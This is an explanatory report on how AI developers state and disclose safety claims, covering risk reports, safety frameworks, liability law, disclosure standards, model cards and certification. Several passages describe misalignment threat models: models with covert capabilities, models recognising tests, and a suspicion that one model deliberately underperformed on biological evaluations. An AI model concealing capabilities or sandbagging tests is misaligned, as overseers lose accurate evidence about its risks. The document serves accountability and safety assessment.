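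These examples are all absolute claims, because each describes Alder 3.1 without comparing it to anything else. A comparative claim would be that Alder 3.1 is harder to misuse than Alder 3.0. Lee and colleagues list comparison as a type of argument, and note that developers often rely on it because AI has few agreed answers to test against. Alder 3.1 could be safer than Alder 3.0 and still be dangerous, and Lee and colleagues point out that the older system may never have had a formal safety assessment.

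Comparing two models also takes more data than it seems to. If attackers succeeded 20 times in 500 against Alder 3.0 and 12 times in 500 against Alder 3.1, Alder might announce a 40% improvement. The difference is 1.6 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 3.8, so Alder 3.1 might be no better. With 2,000 attempts against each model and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 2.7, and Alder could reasonably claim an improvement.

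A developer can also divide a broad claim into smaller ones, so that a critic can dispute one without disputing the whole report. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued from eight numbered claims, such as that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. "Unlikely" is imprecise, however, since it could mean a probability of 5% or 30%.

### What developers commit to

A developer that claims to have followed its safety framework has said very little if the framework is vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion.

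Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion, was 54%.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

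Some company had already made each commitment counted in the peer ceiling, which weakens the excuse that better commitments are impossible. Most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors, especially in governance. For risk analysis, even the ceiling is low, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to analyze the risks of frontier models well.

Many of the low scores come from vague wording in the frameworks. Companies wrote that they would act "as appropriate" or "may consider" a pause, and an outsider cannot show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

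The scores measure commitments on paper, and a company with a weak framework may behave better than it promised. The authors acknowledge this and say that their scoring involved subjective judgement. They worked at SaferAI, which had rated AI companies before, and another group might weight the criteria differently. The scores also apply to the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so its score of 34% may no longer be accurate. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to follow unilaterally.

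Outside review can also catch errors in developers' statements about evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make and no longer had any issue with how the company presented the evidence.

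### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the factor of two

The possibility METR raised became the subject of a larger dispute in November 2026. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met its threshold for AI research, which involves a doubling. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the model had met the threshold.

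*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold. The first is if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that. The second is if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

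Anthropic had already come close in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's risk report described the acceleration as "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was accurate, but a member of the public could have read it as 1.3.

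In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

METR's November figure comes from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The growth rate covers successive models, including unreleased ones, and includes improvement from every cause.

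In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and alone would have raised progress to around 1.7 times the old rate. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

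According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did not believe internal use of Mythos 5.2 sped up its total research progress by a factor of 2. This does not contradict METR's estimate of 1.9, which is below 2 and measures a different quantity. The estimates also cover different models. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of what METR calls Model 3, while METR's estimate also drew on the more capable Model 4.

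Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met. He cites an estimate of 1.88, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 refits of the calculation gave 2 or more. Those numbers suggest Anthropic was probably right that the threshold had not been met, but the chance that it was wrong was substantial. Anthropic called its assessment uncertain. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought the threshold had already been crossed.

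Other choices of method favour Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. If that progress was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

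Anthropic based its 10 November announcement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. It reasoned that much of the evidence comes late, since a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind that progress is complete. A company that waited for proof might take precautions too late.

Zinner concludes that the system card and the filing can both be true, and the wording supports him. But the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so the filing matters more for what Anthropic must do next. Someone who read only the system card would have learned that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, but not that Anthropic was about to declare it met. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

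Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too. His second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence could increase the danger it describes.

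Readers must therefore trust METR where they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic. METR is better placed to be impartial. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models.

### What a false declaration can cost

California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their own frameworks. Like the Illinois law, SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Its narrow definition of catastrophic risk would probably exclude Alder's claim about cyberattacks.

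Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $1 million every 16 minutes. For a company that size, the embarrassment of a public case would probably hurt more than the fine. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also forbids false or misleading statements by large developers and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

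Federal consumer-protection law covers a wider range of claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements that matter to customers, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement mentions tests, the company needs to have at least those tests. The FTC could therefore act against Alder over its claim "safe against misuse" even if no customer was harmed.

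The FTC has applied this rule to claims that a system resists attack. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software, of lacking adequate evidence that a photograph or video could not fool its system. The company settled and agreed not to misrepresent its software's accuracy or its ability to detect such tricks. Reuters (2026) reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. The investigation does not establish that any company made a deceptive claim.

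Securities law could cost a company that sells shares much more. Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document that describes a company to prospective investors, on 26 October 2026. Once it takes effect, buyers of the shares can sue over a material falsehood or omission in it, generally without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. An opinion can also be misleading if the company omits important facts about the basis for it. Congress gave listed companies some protection for forecasts but excluded initial public offerings, so that protection does not cover any expectations about future models in Anthropic's registration statement.

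A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Zinner traces a related change in Anthropic's filing. In October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. Anthropic has not explained the edit, but securities lawyers recommend this sort of correction.

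Critics of liability argue that it makes companies say less. It is hard to catch a developer breaking a vague framework, so fines for breaches reward vagueness. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. Lawyers may also bury useful facts under general warnings. Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of risk factors, and thezvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company repeats itself and plays down the danger.

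The objection is strong where publication is voluntary, because a company that expects to be sued over a system card can publish a shorter one, but it is weaker where the law also requires publication. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and to report on each new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Investors can sue over material omissions from a registration statement, so Anthropic had a legal reason to mention the threshold there and much less reason to announce it elsewhere.

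Liability also gives developers a reason to prefer precise claims to sweeping ones. Alder's report of 12 successes in 500 attempts remains true if someone later finds a new jailbreak, while a single well-publicised attack could discredit the claim "safe against misuse". Legislators who want more of these precise claims should specify what developers have to report, including failed safeguards and untested conditions, because the threat of a lawsuit alone gives companies little reason to disclose such details.

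## How detailed disclosure works

Alder's revised claim is precise enough to repeat, but readers still can't judge it because it is too short to show whether the testers used the best jailbreaks available, who decided that an answer counted as working help, or why Alder considers 2.4% acceptable. Developers answer questions like these in a detailed disclosure, such as a system card or risk report, which often runs to a hundred pages or more.

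### What an outsider needs to know

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer should report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They took advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports |
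|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and weapon the test concerns; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the skill; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version; the safeguards active during the test; the techniques used to get the best performance |
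| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why a human comparison would not work |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence; what would have overturned it; forecasts; time allowed for interpretation before release; disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so no test has to meet all 28. Twenty would apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline. Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a full version, worth one. For example, a developer that uses a model to grade answers earns half a point for naming the model and a full point for also explaining any modifications.

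The threat determines which tests are relevant. In one of the standard's examples, a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 wants to make a known dangerous pathogen. Laboratory technique is a major barrier for them, so a test of laboratory troubleshooting is informative. The same test would be much less informative about the threat from a state weapons programme that already employs trained virologists.

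A developer also has to report how hard it tried to get the model to perform well, which is called elicitation. Suppose a model has an independent 30% chance of solving a laboratory problem on each attempt. A developer that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 30%, while one that allows ten and counts the best will report 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts could think they describe different models.

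Safeguards can distort results in a similar way. Testing with safeguards on measures the protection ordinary users encounter, while testing with them off measures what the model can do for someone with a jailbreak. If a developer publishes only the results with safeguards on, the model may look much less dangerous than it is. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both ways.

Scores also need a comparison and a margin of error. In another of the standard's examples, science undergraduates score 60% on a test, and the developer registers in advance that a model score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A threshold set in advance would also have settled Mowshowitz's question about Mythos 5.2. But a short test may not show whether a model is above or below the threshold. A model that answered 27 of 48 questions correctly would score 56%, with a 95% confidence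 interval from 42% to 70%. At that score, the test would need about 700 questions for the whole interval to fall below 60%.

STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not the safety of the model. A developer could earn full marks for a poor test of a dangerous model, as long as readers could see what was wrong with the test. STREAM is also aimed at benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also reported expert red-teaming and two uplift trials, which compare how well people do with and without a model's help. A developer could meet every STREAM criterion and still leave out important details of a trial, such as how it assigned people to the two groups.

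### Applying STREAM to a system card

In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic assesses the risk from automated AI research as low. It gives three reasons: the model remains well below the company's human researchers and engineers, it speeds up research in line with current trends, and METR's outside testing produced consistent findings. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for chemical and biological tests but expect it to extend easily to AI self-improvement. The table applies seven of STREAM's criteria to Anthropic's passage.

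| Criterion | In the passage | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Fable 5.1 | Whether Anthropic tested the released version or an earlier one |
| Safeguards during testing | None mentioned for the research tests | Which safeguards were on |
| Human baseline | Anthropic's researchers and engineers | The tasks, the number of people and their scores |
| Uncertainty | No figure | An interval and the number of runs |
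| Conclusion and evidence | Low risk, with three reasons | The tests behind each reason |
| What would overturn the conclusion | Nothing | A result that would have raised the rating |
| Disagreements | METR's findings are "consistent" | Any reservations METR had |

The passage comes from a summary, and STREAM gives credit for details anywhere in the same document, so these gaps alone don't determine the card's score. A reader would need to look for the missing details in the relevant chapter before relying on the word "low".

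Summaries can also be wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the executive summary described alignment risk as "low" while the detailed section said "very low". It also corrected the description of one benchmark, which included a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it produced the published scores. An outsider who followed the original description would have graded the answers differently and might have wondered why the scores did not match.

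### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second periodic risk report on 14 August 2026. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and covers four threat models, or ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic raised its risk rating for two of them, but rated neither above "low".

The longest argument concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer does not want. Anthropic divides the argument into eight claims, mainly about Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The first four are about how dangerous the models are likely to be:

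1. They are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being caught.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about has low expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown is very unlikely.
4. Severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has low expected harm.

Claims 5 and 6 are about safeguards, which Anthropic considers likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from pervasive misalignment. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough threats, and Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

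The argument relies heavily on Claim 3 because the safeguards are weakest against pervasive misalignment. Anthropic supports Claim 3 with evidence from earlier models, from training processes designed adversarially, from the training of the current models and from its alignment assessment. Considering each kind of evidence separately, it rates pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" on two and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Considering all four together, it rates pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely".

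That step is sound only if the four kinds of evidence are reasonably independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of pervasive misalignment are 1 to 4 based on experience with earlier models, and that each of the other three kinds of evidence cuts the odds to a third. If those three are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 108, a probability of about 1%. If they would all miss the same problem, and so count as only one piece of evidence, the odds fall only to 1 to 12, a probability of about 8%.

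Anthropic lists four limitations, which help critics find the weak points. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, which would undermine Claim 1. Their capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, so earlier models may be a poor guide to later ones. They may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, which would weaken the alignment assessment behind Claim 3. Context-dependent misalignment may also be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, contrary to Claim 4.

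Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The report also discloses a gap in safeguards against biological weapons. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, an internal setting had switched off both the filters meant to block conversations about such weapons and the logging of their alerts. The gap lasted eleven months and affected platforms on which some 50,000 contractors rated the models' answers. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search almost 133 million exchanges for dangerous content, and it flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly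 concerning malicious use, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

These figures let outsiders follow the search from the full set down to the last 62 conversations. They also show that humans reviewed only what Claude Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the results are reassuring only if the model missed few dangerous exchanges. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it did not know about.

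Outside reviewers have seen different amounts of Anthropic's evidence. For its review of the February risk report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For the August report, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version. They call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument was coherent, but could not check Anthropic's account of its own systems against records. The review appeared on 20 October, 67 days after the report.

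Anthropic also had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, with access to confidential documents, source code and many internal Slack channels. The review, which took 24 minutes according to Clubic, found the section honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed, but criticised a passage as more reassuring than the facts supported, because a data-exclusion mechanism mentioned there had failed several times. Mythos 5 is one of the models under assessment, so its general approval is weak evidence. The specific criticism is more useful because Anthropic's staff can check it.

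OpenAI built its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol around capability thresholds. thezvi reports that OpenAI judged that both models met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, and that only Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. A threshold is easier to understand than eight linked claims, but it describes a model's capability, so readers still have to work out how much risk remains after safeguards.

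OpenAI disclosed several unflattering results. One was weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which it said it had adjusted the models to address. It also included results from outside evaluators that disagreed with its own. OpenAI's biological tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, whereas Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that Astra recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, though the evaluators may have measured different skills. Either way, a reader who had seen only OpenAI's tests would have trusted them too much.

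### Different versions for different readers

A developer can write a short summary for the public, a redacted report for specialists, and a full version for regulators or reviewers who agree to keep it confidential. Each version should support the same conclusion. If the summary omits a serious doubt that appears in the full version, the public receives a different claim.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice distinguishes between audiences in this way. The Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must submit a Model Report before release and update it as risks change. It covers:

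- how the developer identified and analysed the risks
- what it did to reduce them
- how the model behaves
- what external evaluators found
- any material changes in the risks.

The Code also requires a developer to repeat its risk assessment if the circumstances that justified accepting the risk are about to change. A regulator can check this much more easily if the developer has written those circumstances down. For instance, if Alder accepted a 2.4% success rate because its input filter was on, it should say so, and switching the filter off should prompt a new assessment.

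The developer must keep a form describing matters such as the model's intended uses, technical design, training data and energy use, and must normally give companies that build products on the model the documentation they need within 14 days of a request. The EU's AI Office can also request the form, and it receives the developer's safety framework unredacted. For the public, developers should publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports when this is needed to reduce risks, but models that count as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. The public may therefore have no summary for a model even when the AI Office holds a detailed report on it.

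Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. Instructions for modifying a pathogen, or a list of attacks that a filter misses, would help an attacker. Training methods may be trade secrets. Test questions lose their value once public, because a later model may learn the answers during training and score well without having the skill being tested.

Anthropic redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It makes the full text available to an internal stress-testing team, other technical employees and some outside reviewers, and asks the reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. Anthropic (2025) used much the same rule in a pilot report that METR reviewed. The commercial reason for redaction is easier to abuse, because the company weighs its own interest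 in secrecy against other people's interest in knowing.

STREAM also lets a developer omit sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. This gives the public some independent assurance that the missing evidence exists.

Readers can often judge a redaction without seeing the hidden text, partly by how much the developer discloses about what it removed. One of STREAM's examples includes a note that the developer has cut four steps of a laboratory protocol, about 600 words. By contrast, Anthropic listed one item in the table of contents of its February 2026 risk report only as "[Appendix redacted]". Anthropic may have had a good reason for the redaction, but outsiders cannot assess it without knowing the appendix's subject.

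A redaction also matters more if the conclusion depends on the missing text. Readers can understand that a model produced a correct recipe for a pathogen without seeing the recipe. But a success rate just below a threshold is central to the conclusion, as Anthropic's private estimate of research acceleration was in August. If the exact figure is too sensitive to publish, the developer can give a range. Publishing "between 1.8 and 2" would have shown how close Anthropic's estimate was to the threshold while revealing little about its methods.

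Outside reviewers should disclose what power the developer had over their work. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, that it redacted nothing, and that they changed none of their conclusions. Without such a statement, readers could not know whether the developer had published a favourable review and suppressed others.

Omissions are harder to notice when nothing marks them. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents, the office of US Representative Casar asked which models, dates and types of evaluation were covered by the 141,006 runs the company had reviewed. It also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm there had been no other incidents. Readers can't tell how much Anthropic left unexamined from even a large number of reviewed runs, unless they also know the total number of runs and how the company selected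 the ones it reviewed.

### How much is missing

Most published results lack the details needed to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting, such as the prompt template or the maximum answer length, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and a third party had reported the same test, third parties had provided 16.6% of these settings and developers 0.0%.

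The benchmarks also had little documentation. The documentation for the median benchmark included 10.7% of the information in the researchers' schema, which they based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who use evaluations.

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A reader with a single score therefore has little idea what another tester would have found. If Alder reports 2.4% and nobody else has run the test, the confidence interval reflects only chance variation within Alder's own test, not the difference that another team with different prompts and attackers might have made.

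The database includes benchmarks for mathematics, coding and other subjects, so these figures do not measure safety reporting specifically. They also depend on what the researchers' software could collect, so a setting described only in a long PDF would presumably count as missing. The low figures are still a fair warning about the evidence usually available, because a buyer comparing models has the same difficulty finding it.

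The gaps matter more for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because their developers cannot supervise how people use them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded models on the hosting site Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| Item | Models | Share |
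|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| A policy on acceptable use | 106 | 21.2% |

A model card counted as having a safety field may disclose very little. Many safety sections give only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and don't report tests, observed failures or the attacks that weaken the model's safeguards. The researchers also searched for safety keywords and found at least one about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters in 256 cards. These words could appear in a disclaimer, so the count does not show that 256 developers ran a relevant test.

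A model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly it was documented (R² below 0.01). The developer mattered more. Meta and Google, for example, used more safety keywords than Alibaba's Qwen. Users evidently download poorly documented models, so market pressure alone seems unlikely to improve model cards.

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card that would list a model's ancestry, the source of its safety training and the results of practical safety tests. Ancestry matters because developers often train one model on another's output, and the new model may copy the older one's refusal behavior. A company that adopts the new model cannot currently tell where that behavior came from or whether anyone has tested it since.

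An earlier, much smaller comparison found a similar imbalance. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) derived 43 documentation requirements from ethical guidelines and other sources and compared them with ten model cards. All ten cards described the quality of the training or evaluation, but they rarely covered security measures. Ten cards are too few to give a reliable percentage.

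### Long reports and machine-readable ones

Critics could object that more detail would make matters worse because hardly anyone will read it. Press coverage of Anthropic's August report lends this some support. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that most coverage led with the misalignment rating. The article considers the filter failure the most serious part of the report, but the failure was in Section 4, and many people who followed the news that day would have missed it.

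But a report can be useful even if few people read it, as long as they understand it and publish what they find. The Next Web's article told people who would never have opened the report about the filter failure. Mowshowitz had doubted the value of periodic risk reports, but he writes in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The Next Web and Mowshowitz would have found much less in a two-page summary.

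Even a buyer with specialist readers cannot easily compare five candidate models using five long reports that have different tests, headings and definitions. In *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose that each AI system carry a risk manifest, a structured file that software can read, check and compare. They model it on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that lets a buyer search for a faulty component without inspecting the source code.

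Their manifest would include measures of bias, energy use and the origin of the training data. Developers would have to report at least one overall fairness measure and one for subgroups, and to measure energy use on a specified task and specified hardware. Resistance to misuse is not among the three main subjects, but the format could accommodate it. An entry for Alder might look like this:

```
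{
  "model": "Alder 3.1",
  "harm": "working help with a cyberattack",
  "test_dates": "2026-03-02/2026-03-13",
  "safeguards_on": ["input filter", "account monitoring"],
  "attempts": 500,
  "successes": 12,
  "languages": ["English"]
}
```

A buyer's software could reject any model without a test date, or flag one tested only in English. It could also calculate the success rate for each model. But ranking models by that rate would mean little until developers agreed on common tests, the equivalent of product category rules.

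The reasoning in a risk report is even harder to put into fields. A manifest could record that Anthropic rates misalignment risk as "low", but not whether its four kinds of evidence for Claim 3 are independent. The manifest would work better as an index to the full report, with each entry pointing to the page that supports it.

*Evaluation Cards* already offers something close to this. Its website traces a headline score to the benchmark, subset and scoring rule behind it, and has separate views for researchers and policymakers. Reuel and colleagues fill it mostly from existing records, because developers have rarely adopted forms they must complete by hand. This means the site cannot show settings that nobody published.

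Wasi and colleagues expect buyers to provide the missing incentive. An executive order and government purchasing rules made software bills of materials a de facto requirement in the United States, and public agencies could demand AI manifests in the same way. Wasi and colleagues also warn that large companies could shape the standard to suit themselves and leave smaller ones with costs they cannot afford. They therefore want an open format, published examples that developers can copy, and public infrastructure to keep costs down.

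## How much a certificate or a declaration proves

Few buyers will read a 186-page risk report before choosing a model. Most will see a label, such as a certificate or a sentence in a launch post, and have to decide how much it should raise their confidence in a safety claim. That depends on how much more often developers obtain or use the label when the claim is true than when it is false.

### The likelihood ratio

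Let T mean that the claim is true and L that it carries the label. The likelihood ratio is

LR = P(L | T) / P(L | not T),

and Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = prior odds × LR.

Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% confidence means odds of 4 to 1. A ratio of 1 leaves a buyer's confidence unchanged, and a ratio below 1 should lower it.

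In an invented example, 1,000 developers could claim that their models resist misuse, and the claim would be true for 800 of them. All 800 make the declaration, and so do 90% of the other 200. A certifier certifies 90% of the developers whose claim is true and 20% of those whose claim is false.

| | Declaration | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| True claims with the label | 800 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
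| False claims with the label | 180 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Odds after seeing the label | 4.4 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Confidence after seeing the label | 82% | 95% |

The declaration barely changes the buyer's confidence because almost everyone makes it. The certificate is much more useful, even though the certifier wrongly refuses 80 good models. If the certifier halved its false-pass rate to 10%, the ratio would double to 9. If it instead stopped refusing good models, the ratio would rise only to 5. A certifier that wants its certificate to be stronger evidence should therefore concentrate on catching false claims.

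The buyer's final confidence also depends on their initial confidence. A buyer might start out only 20% confident if the claim was that nobody could jailbreak the model. The same certificate would raise their confidence to 53%, while the declaration would raise it only to 22%.

A missing certificate is also evidence. In the example, 80 of the 240 models without one resist misuse, so a buyer who learns that a model has no certificate should be only 33% confident that it resists misuse. This assumes that every developer applied. If most never apply, a missing certificate is weak evidence, and how much a certificate proves depends partly on which developers choose to apply.

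Nobody appears to have measured these rates for an AI safety label, though investigators and economists have come closer to doing so for appliances, websites and factories.

### Fictitious products and the Energy Star label

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers and 20 products. The companies had little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, but all four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then made up efficiency figures for each product that met the programme's requirements.

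Energy Star approved 15 of the 20 products, rejected two, and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, probably because nobody read the description. Another approved product was an air cleaner that appeared on its maker's website as a space heater with a feather duster attached.

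All 20 claims were false, so the share that received the label, 75%, is an estimate of P(L | not T). Even if every genuine product received the label, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.3, and the label would raise a buyer's confidence from 80% to 84%. The estimate is rough, because GAO chose the products itself and tried only 20.

The programme required outside verification for four of the products. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after the designated testing body told them it had never tested the fan, and they rejected a light bulb after a similar check. But they approved the air cleaner after its fictitious maker assured them by email that it met a laboratory's ozone standard, and they never contacted the laboratory. They made no decision on the fourth product, a string of decorative lights. Of the 16 products that needed no outside verification, officials approved 14 and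 rejected none.

The requirement worked only when an official contacted the third party. If a system card mentions an outside evaluator, a buyer can likewise ask the evaluator which version it tested and whether it agrees with the developer's summary.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy, which ran the programme, agreed that it relied on manufacturers to certify their own products, but said other controls took effect once a product was on sale: the agencies tested some high-volume products, manufacturers tested and reported their competitors, and lying to the government was a crime. GAO noted that the forms cited the wrong title of the US Code for that crime.

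GAO did not test the controls on products already on sale, so its result may make the label look worse than it was. Real manufacturers have customers and a reputation to lose, so they probably submit false figures less often than investigators paid to do so. Competitors' complaints had also eventually led the Department of Energy to order LG to stop labelling some refrigerators, though people had already bought some by then.

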